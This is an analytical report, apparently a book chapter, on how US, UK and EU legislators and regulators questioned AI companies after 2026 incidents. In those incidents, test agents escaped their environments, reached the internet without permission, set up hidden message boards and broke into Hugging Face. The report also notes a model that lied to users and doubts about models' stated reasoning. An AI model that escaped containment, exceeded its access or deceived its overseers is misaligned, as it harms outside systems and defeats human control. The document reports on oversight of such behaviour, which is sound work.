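Casar is not a neutral judge of the reply, since in September he was preparing to sponsor the House version of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development. But his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) links to both companies' replies, so readers can check his verdict.

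### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic received a letter on 10 August, with 17 questions and the same deadline. The text from Representative Casar's office (2026) repeats many of the questions to OpenAI almost word for word, including the one about models acting outside their boundaries in the past year. Anthropic replied on time, but Casar (2026) complained that it too had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. Neither company gave the yearly count, so he could not make the most direct comparison between them.

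Anthropic had found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Casar asked which models, period and kinds of test that number covered, and whether the company could now say there had been no other incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident within a week of his questions.

The most searching question in either letter was about Anthropic's evidence for what its models had believed. Anthropic attributed the three incidents to faulty test arrangements rather than a failure of alignment, meaning a flaw in the models' aims, reasoning that the models thought the internet they had reached was simulated. Its published evidence for this seemed to be the models' written reasoning. The members cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that such reasoning often omits what really drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether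 the company had tested the belief in some other way, such as measuring activity inside the model or rerunning the test under changed conditions.

According to Casar, Anthropic said it had run follow-up experiments but disclosed very little about the results. It did say that its Mythos 5 model had correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs.

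Because Casar had written to both companies, he could use OpenAI's actions as a standard for Anthropic. OpenAI had published a full technical report on 26 August and was holding back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Casar asked Anthropic whether and when it would publish a report of comparable depth, and whether it would also hold back comparable training runs. It is unclear how much the August letters contributed to OpenAI's report, since the company was already facing questions from Hugging Face's customers, the press and state prosecutors.

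### Letters from the Senate

Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote from a stronger position because he chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* dates his letter to Sam Altman to 9 September. Hawley asked 16 questions and, according to Solender and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, demanded a wide range of documents about the incident and the company's policies. He set a deadline of 1 October for the answers and documents. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the request covered internal communications. These could be more revealing than the answers, because a company writes its answers knowing what its critics suspect, while a message from May or June would show what its staff thought at the time.

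Hawley asked OpenAI why it had kept testing after seeing signs of "rogue AI activity". Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, checked this charge against the company's account. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI said it had not understood the implications. It rebuilt the affected service and resumed cybersecurity evaluations in July, and the agents quickly set up the message board again. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

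Hawley could therefore treat the continued testing as established and ask who had allowed it and what they knew, which only OpenAI's internal records could show. He also asked about every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. This request is much larger, and OpenAI may not have complete records from its early years.

OpenAI's public response was to tell reporters that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley had already complained that the company "redacted many important details" from that report. His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline, but no reply to his 16 questions appears to be public. OpenAI may have answered privately, in which case it had a legal reason to be careful, because the law against false statements to Congress covers investigations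 under a committee's authority. It is much less clear that the law covers replies to a letter from individual members, such as Casar's.

Two Democratic senators wrote letters at about the same time. One of them, Richard Blumenthal, asked OpenAI seven questions, with answers due on 24 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, and he asked how the company had missed them for weeks. He also asked whether OpenAI had rejected any recommendations from its board's Safety and Security Committee, which meeting minutes could show, and requested copies of those recommendations.

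Senator Chris Van Hollen called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI sent reporters the same statement in response to both Van Hollen and Hawley. In a 2024 letter from Senator Schatz's office, senators had similarly asked whether OpenAI would commit to giving US agencies its next foundation model to test before release. A commitment like that is easy to check later by finding out whether the agencies received the model.

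### Questions to British ministers

British MPs can also question AI companies indirectly, through ministers. An MP submits a written question to a government department, a minister replies, and Parliament publishes both. This works best when the government holds the information itself, as it does with AISI's tests.

In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had given AISI early access to their most recent models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

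That policy can protect trade secrets, such as the existence of an unreleased model, and a company that gives AISI access voluntarily might stop if ministers discussed it. But the MP was asking about early access to models that had since gone on sale, and did not ask what the tests had found. If ministers never say which companies deny AISI access, those companies avoid one of the few pressures that a voluntary system can put on them.

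Questions about policy are even easier to deflect. In April an MP asked for the government's assessment of requiring independent safety checks before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan began his reply with the same point-of-use policy he cited in January.

A select committee chair's letter carries more weight than a single MP's question, but it doesn't guarantee an answer either. In her letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan four sets of questions about AI safety for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Her question about which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had a factual answer in existing law. Others called for a judgement, such as how much confidence the government had in developers' safety tests. She also asked about Matt Clifford, who had taken a job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced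 Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. She set a deadline of 18 September and said she intended to publish the reply.

A different minister replied that day. McDonald (2026) discussed only ARIA, in detail. Clifford had resigned as chair two days after Onwurah's letter and would stay in the post until 6 November. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was managing the conflict of interest. McDonald said that Narayan would answer the safety questions separately. No such answer appears to have become public, and Onwurah's committee was poorly placed to press for one because it had lost its AI remit.

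Liam Byrne, whose committee took over the subject, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation and did get a reply, though not a very informative one. Narayan (2026) answered a week later that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject. He enclosed an article he had written for *The Times* and said that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions".

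Byrne also pressed AISI with a public letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). He complained that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming his committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. He copied the letter to Narayan, and AISI then appeared at the October hearing.

### Gestures or groundwork

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, called Hawley's investigation "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the industry. It doubted that OpenAI would comply, given how the company had treated the House members. The record up to December gives that doubt some support, since legislators set several deadlines but did not get the logs, and much of what they received was already public.

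OpenAI responded differently to a body that could compel it. After California's attorney general issued a subpoena, the company told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information. A letter can also have more force when a prosecutor sends it. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Casar and his colleagues missed an opportunity by not asking either company to do the same, because a committee that issues a subpoena in January cannot obtain logs that a company deleted in August.

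The better argument for the letters is that they help committees take stronger measures later. A committee drafting a subpoena could take its demands almost directly from Casar's list of unanswered questions, and could show that it had first sought voluntary answers. Written answers also commit a company to a version of events that later documents may contradict. When Democrats take control of the Senate in January, Hawley will lose his chairmanship, but members of the new majority can pursue both his questions and Blumenthal's.

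Legislators can also use a poor answer as evidence for a new law. Blumenthal argued in his letter that OpenAI's conduct showed the need for the compulsory independent audits in his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In Britain, the November report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed model access and incident reporting, the subjects on which ministers had told MPs little, among the gaps in the law.

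In mid-September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Speaker Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes, and the House began its recess for the midterm elections a day early.

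## What companies said when committees questioned them

A witness at a hearing has to answer at once, in front of rivals and reporters, without the weeks a company can spend on a letter. Members can ask what a vague phrase means, or ask a witness to respond to a critic's account of them. Even so, much of what AI companies have said at hearings has been opinion about what the law should be, and they have said less about what goes on inside their own companies, which outsiders cannot find out for themselves.

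### Sam Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Speaking under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, he proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted independent audits, and suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

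Altman also gave assurances in private. In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from people who had worked on AI at Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, a senator said at the hearing that Altman had promised safeguards and "red teams", groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, during an earlier conversation in the senator's office. When a company makes a promise in private like this, other members have no exact words to hold it to.

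On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how to win the AI race with China, called by the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz. This time he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. A licence to develop AI is slightly different from approval of each model, but both make a company wait for official permission.

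OpenAI had changed its position again by September 2026. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and* describes a policy paper in which the company called for compulsory national requirements, including independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. According to the article, a rich company can absorb the cost of such testing more easily than a small one, but OpenAI's self-interest does not make it wrong. The Hugging Face incident gave the company an obvious reason to reconsider, but it had taken three positions in little more than three years, so legislators who want to use its support for regulation should probably do so quickly.

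### The people companies send

Altman spoke for OpenAI at both Senate hearings. When legislators in New York and London questioned the big developers in October 2026, no chief executive came. In July Anthropic had sent a recently hired engineer to the European Parliament's internal market committee, whose members could not insist on anyone else. An engineer may explain a safety test better than a lobbyist can, but a new one wasn't there for earlier decisions and has little authority to promise anything.

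Heads of government can reach company leaders more easily than committees can. On 28 November Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he pressed both on what they were seeing in their research and how much the pace of progress worried them. Two days later he told the Liaison Committee that AI development might soon involve few humans or none. Because a private call leaves no transcript, MPs could not check how far the two men's answers supported his statement.

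A committee also needs documents on which to question a witness. Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee met on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's internal documents were due, so the senators had no guarantee of seeing them before the hearing.

### New York City Council

New York City Council questioned company witnesses under oath on 5 October. Meta had agreed in late September to attend. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, did not attend, even after the city subpoenaed SpaceX.

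Three of the four witnesses worked on policy: Morgan Dwyer for OpenAI, Alice Friend for Google and Shane Cahill for Meta. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs its Frontier Red Team. The day's schedule had 14 panels and dozens of speakers.

Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Dwyer replied "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none was "remotely acceptable". Friend said the scientific basis was not rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. Cahill did not want to be imprecise. Menin concluded that no company there could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening", and called the answers "troubling at best".

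Friend's answer was defensible, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. According to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026), Graham said that Anthropic had worked for four years on quantifying risks, including those in biology and cybersecurity, and had published reports on how likely it thought certain threats were. Council staff could read those reports and ask how Anthropic had reached its estimates.

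Dwyer also gave the council a standard it could apply to her own company, OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, she said developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control. A committee could ask OpenAI whether it has put that case in writing for its next large training run and, if so, request the document, its date and the names of those who approved it.

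Menin then asked all four to commit, under oath, to holding back any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Dwyer answered that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. She said that outside parties and the American and British governments contributed to its evaluations, and that the company had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. Her answer left the final judgement with OpenAI, which the commitment Menin wanted was meant to prevent. Graham called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process, which is also not a promise to abide by the results.

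The oath could do little about answers like these. A witness can be punished for a false statement, but when a company says it will release only what it considers safe, it is describing its own opinion, which nobody could easily prove false. An oath has more force when the question is about a past event. When asked about researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for sharing information about rogue agents, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason. She could say only that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. The person who made the decision would have found the question much harder to avoid.

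The council also heard from three former employees of AI developers. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined remotely. Their forecasts are no easier to verify than the companies' reassurances, although the greater transparency Kokotajlo called for would help others judge between them.

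Council members were already considering several bills that would make companies disclose information about AI tools, require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, set up a city-run "kill switch" and give whistleblowers a share of any fines. Graham told them that state and local governments had a role in regulation. Friend wanted a "comprehensive" federal framework, which could leave less for a city council to regulate.

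### The House of Commons prepares its questions

Eight days later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned companies in London. The letters it had sent on 22 September contained ten questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). They covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and whether executives who approve a release should be personally responsible. LBC reported that the committee also wanted written answers before the session. UK Parliament published questions in advance, including whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of incidents in which a model deceived people, got round its safeguards or copied itself without permission.

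UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels, starting an hour apart. The first panel was Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving, whom Infobae describes as former employees turned whistleblowers. The second was Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. The four companies shared an hour, so each had about 15 minutes, including MPs' questions.

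All four worked on policy. Booth-Smith is also a member of the House of Lords, so the committee could not have summoned him if he had refused to appear, although it could have tried to summon one of his colleagues.

The former employees questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure on its staff. In reply, Duff Gordon pointed to the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that OpenAI was "not racing to the bottom". The committee's published questions had asked what would prevent a "race to the bottom in safety". Advance notice stops witnesses from pleading ignorance, but it also gave Duff Gordon three weeks to prepare that answer.

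OpenAI had announced the cancellation in his example two weeks earlier, but he added a reason for it. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he says the model "didn't refuse enough", meaning that it went along with too many requests it should have turned down. Earlier public accounts had stressed its tendency to lie to users. MPs could ask OpenAI for the refusal rates of this model and its predecessor, and for the rate that would have been good enough. The answers would show whether the company had applied a fixed standard or decided case by case.

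Booth-Smith told MPs that Anthropic thought its "deployed models" were safe and had measures in place to reduce the risks. That wording leaves out models still in training. He said the most immediate risk was in cybersecurity, where the company's Mythos model was finding "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month". He also said models could do real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. An outsider could check the vulnerability figure by asking Anthropic how many it had confirmed and how many it had reported to the software's makers.

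### Where the companies stood on binding rules

The companies disagreed most clearly about whether safety rules should be compulsory. Booth-Smith said they should be, and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon was more cautious, wanting some elements to be compulsory, starting with incident reporting, and supporting an international convention. When Larter was asked directly whether he backed a binding legal framework, he replied that Google DeepMind's priority was to work on standards. Sherman welcomed the fact that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors.

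The table compares these answers with what the same companies had told New York the week before.

| Company | New York City Council, 5 October | House of Commons committee, 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Welcomed "smart regulation", with a role for state and local government | Rules should be compulsory |
| OpenAI | Voluntary commitments are not enough; supported rules specific to frontier models | Some elements should be compulsory, starting with incident reporting |
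| Google and Google DeepMind | Supported a "comprehensive" federal framework | Priority is to work on standards |
| Meta | Described its own multi-layered safety system | Pointed to existing sector regulators |

Google's two answers are hard to reconcile. Friend had asked for a comprehensive framework in the United States, but Larter would not endorse a binding one in Britain. The company may prefer a single set of American rules to separate rules in each country, which would be reasonable for a global business, but Larter is not reported to have said so. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had also publicly supported Amodei's call in September to slow frontier development. MPs could fairly ask how the company expected a slowdown to hold if no law required its competitors to take part.

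Meta has been more consistent. In February Sherman told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain's AI strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, differed from the other company heads, arguing that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, Fladgate reports.

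The human rights committee heard Sherman's case and disagreed. It found that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It also found that regulating AI at the point of use leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Some regulators had told the committee that they lacked resources more than legal powers, which suggests that more money would help with the harms they already cover, but it would not give any of them the authority to inspect an unreleased model.

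Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Wired that he had wanted the hearing to expose the differences between the companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. The companies did disagree, which shows that the industry has no common position, even though several company heads had endorsed Amodei's call. The hearing didn't show which company is safest, because a developer's position on strict laws doesn't determine how carefully it runs its tests.

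### If the security services gave a warning

MPs asked what companies would do if MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ or AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. As they spoke, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, was giving his annual account of threats to the country. Of the possible misuses of AI, he gave most weight to its potential to transform biological weapons, though he said this had not yet happened.

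OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would act, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Duff Gordon promised that OpenAI would look into the warning immediately and treat it as a matter of the highest importance. If OpenAI controlled the model, he said, it could pause deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would take a model off the market if any of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

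Booth-Smith's promise is firmer because he said what Anthropic would do, while Duff Gordon said what OpenAI could do. But Anthropic would still decide whether the evidence was convincing. An intelligence agency might be unable to show its evidence to a private American company without revealing a source. AISI might have no test results to show if Anthropic had not let it test the model, as with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

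The two witnesses also said that they could not always switch a model off, because other companies may run it on their own infrastructure. Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI does not always control a model that someone else makes available. This qualification matters more than the promise, because a minister in an emergency would need to know which models OpenAI could withdraw within hours and which would need another company's help. Developers' contracts with those companies should contain much of this information, and a committee could ask for the relevant clauses.

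A House of Lords committee had raised the same subject in 2023 and learned much less. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Sherman, of Meta, and Larter, then at Microsoft, whether their companies could recall a model identified as unsafe. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*, Sherman said it depended on the technology and how people used it, then talked about the responsible use guide Meta had published with its Llama model. Larter did not respond, though the session was short of time. Meta had let people download Llama and run it on their own computers, so it could not recall every copy.

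### From the hearing to a report

The day after the hearing, Byrne announced a long-term inquiry by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. He complained of "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", and said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. The committee plans to keep the inquiry open as it finishes individual pieces of work, check the companies' accounts against independent evidence, track commitments and return to unanswered questions. Following up in this way could discourage vague answers, because a company that expects no second hearing loses little by giving one at the first.

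In *Guardrails for growth*, published five weeks after the hearing, the committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers of high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A significant change to a system's capabilities, use or safeguards would trigger a new assessment. The rules would apply during development as well as after release, so they would cover the models that Booth-Smith's assurance left out.

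Some of the committee's recommendations go no further than what companies had already accepted. Duff Gordon had named incident reporting as the place to start, so OpenAI would find it awkward to oppose the committee's call to make it compulsory. The companies may more strongly resist a regulator that could pause training, which developers now decide for themselves. Duff Gordon supported "some" compulsory elements and Larter preferred standards, but neither position commits their companies to accepting such a regulator. The committee also listed models whose release cannot be reversed as one of ten weaknesses in British safeguards, and a promise to withdraw a model cannot solve that problem.

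Ministers had not adopted the committee's plan by the end of November. In his statement after the Liaison Committee hearing, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Like the committee, he wants quick reporting of incidents and outside checks on how developers manage risk. The committee had warned, however, that pursuing an international agreement must not delay protections at home. By convention the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, so a formal answer is due in January.

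### Which questions produced facts

Witnesses in New York testified under oath, which Commons committees rarely require, but MPs in London got more useful answers about what companies would do in an emergency. This was mainly because of how the MPs framed their questions. Menin asked for the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows, and for a broad pledge that a witness could replace with a weaker one. The MPs described a particular situation and asked what would happen next, so witnesses had to explain where their control over a model ends. Others can verify that answer because it depends on contracts and computers.

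Officials gave the plainest answers in London, for a similar reason. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole British regime was voluntary for the time being. The question had only two possible answers, and anyone could check hers against the law. MPs could have asked the companies more questions like this, such as whether and on what date they had given AISI their newest model before release.

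A witness's seniority seems to matter most for questions about decisions. Duff Gordon could describe the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but others had made the decision, and Dwyer could not explain the dismissals at all. For questions about tests, a committee is better off with someone who runs them, such as Graham. New York questioned him under oath, but its time would have been better spent on individual results than on the odds of disaster. An ideal panel would include both such a person and the executive who approves releases, so that neither could refer a question to an absent colleague.

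Neither hearing gave members enough time for repeated follow-up questions, but they can ask some of these afterwards in writing. The London committee could ask OpenAI which of its models run on other companies' systems and how quickly it could have each one shut down. The committee could also ask Anthropic who would decide whether a warning from MI5 was convincing. Since the inquiry is still open, Byrne could then recall the witnesses and question them on their replies.

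## Binding demands from the EU AI Office

A developer that gives the EU AI Office an incomplete answer risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whereas with a parliamentary committee it risks criticism. The Office has had the power to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent binding questions to more than 30 companies but had not fined any of them.

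The Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and that companies use to build chatbots and agents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, must also address dangers of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control.

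The European Commission explains in its guidance on these models that the rules bind any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Californian developer that wants to keep selling in Europe therefore has to answer the Office. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

### From informal talks to a fine

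Since August 2025, the Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, asking how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and plans to use its formal powers where they are not enough.

Before August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on each company's goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model but had not yet discussed access. AISI, which has no legal powers, had already tested Mythos.

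The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out the formal powers under the law as amended in July 2026. Most of these powers legally belong to the Commission, which acts through the Office.

Under Article 91, the Office can demand the documents that the Act already requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Its request for information must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, as they often do to letters from legislators, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they write.

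Article 92 lets the Office test the model itself when the answers to a request for information are insufficient, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for this access. The Office can ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. It can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers do, because a developer could otherwise see which tests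 the Office used and prepare its next model for them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses such a request can be fined. A provider can also offer its own remedy during talks with the Office. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make it legally binding and take no further action. The promises that companies made to MPs in October are not legally binding.

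Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it shows that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It first sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each new step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

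The Office does not have to take these steps in order. It can skip the informal talks, and it can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first sending an RFI. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it has found an apparent breach.

British ministers have no comparable power, but the EU's may be open to challenge. The power to order interim measures appears in procedural rules that the Commission adopted itself, and Articles 91 to 93 do not mention it. A company that lost a launch to such measures could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators never granted.

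### The price of refusing to answer

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for model providers at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaking the Act's main rules, ignoring an RFI, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model and disobeying a request for measures. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower cap of 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the Act has no such tier for models.

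The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or hiring tools. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, a company that gives the authorities false information about a product can be fined up to 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. The amendments of July 2026 changed parts of Article 99 but not Article 101.

If the fine for refusing to answer were at most a third of the fine for the offence the answer would reveal, a company could save money by staying silent. Setting the same ceiling for both removes that advantage. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The Commission has to keep any fine in proportion to the offence, though, so a late or careless reply would be unlikely to cost anything close to that.

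### Questions about models and questions about products

EU regulators often distinguish between a simple request for information, which a company may decline, and a request made by formal decision, which it must answer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this distinction to the AI Act for products only, though some accounts apply it to every request for information under the Act.

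The Office can request information about a product by simple request or by decision. A company doesn't have to reply to a simple request, but any reply must be correct and not misleading. If the Office makes the request by decision, the company must answer, but it can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision. For models, there is only one kind of request for information. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to answer the Office's questions about their models.

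The Omnibus also put the Office in charge of products that a company builds on its own model. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app appear to fit that description, so the Office has two sets of powers over the same companies. The table compares the two sets of powers.

| Power | Over a model | Over a product the company builds on its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | One kind of request, which the company must answer | Simple request, which it may decline, or a decision, which it must obey |
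| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | Article 101 mentions them but sets no rate | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, per day |
| Enter offices and copy records | Not in Articles 91–93 | Yes, at premises in the EU |
| Order the company to keep data | Not in Articles 91–93 | Yes |
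| Test the technology | Yes, including access to weights and source code | Yes, with explanations from the company |
| Duty to publish decisions | Not in Articles 91–93 or 101 | Yes, for binding commitments and findings of non-compliance |

The Office's powers over models are better for finding out what a model can do, because they give it access to the weights. To investigate what people at the company did, its powers over products are more useful, since they let officials visit offices, question staff and order the company to preserve its logs. The investigation of the summer's break-ins needs both kinds of evidence, but the break-ins happened during tests, so the Office may find it hard to show that any product was involved. The best records are probably in California, and the Office can inspect only premises in the EU.

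### What a signature on the Code of Practice buys

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that describes how a provider can meet its obligations under the Act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta did not sign. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more, and has told other companies to expect more requests for information and to give more detailed replies.

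A provider that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the Office can still conclude that the provider fell short. The European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory is obeying the law. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of what the company promised under the Code, but Article 101 does not specify whether this should raise or lower the amount. A company could reasonably ask for leniency if it kept its promises, but the Office could also judge it against those written promises if it broke them.

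In the Office's first few months, a company's recent conduct seems to have mattered more than whether it had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, but both received binding requests within weeks of the powers taking effect. They are also the only companies the Commission has named as receiving a second round of questions.

### The first requests

The Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while other accounts give 24 August. Either way, it had waited less than a month. In May, Christoph had suggested that prompt, routine requests would set a baseline for supervision, whereas waiting for a company to fail would make the Office look like a regulator that only reacts.

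The requests covered two subjects, one of which was safety and security. The Office asked how companies protect their models, use outside experts to test them, and monitor them after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Office also sent companies guidance on conducting outside evaluations, so a company that falls short next time will find it harder to claim it didn't know what the Office expected.

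The other set of demands was about copyright. According to Mondaq, it went to companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks with the Office. Companies that did join the talks therefore seem to have avoided at least this set.

Reports conflict on how many companies received each set of questions. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about 10 companies received the security questions and about 20 received the copyright questions. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa, gives a total of more than 30, which roughly fits her figures. Mondaq reports more than 30 for copyright alone, and may have mistaken the total for the copyright figure.

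The Commission did not name any recipients at first. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. No parliamentary committee described so far has managed to question a Chinese developer. Virkkunen also said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

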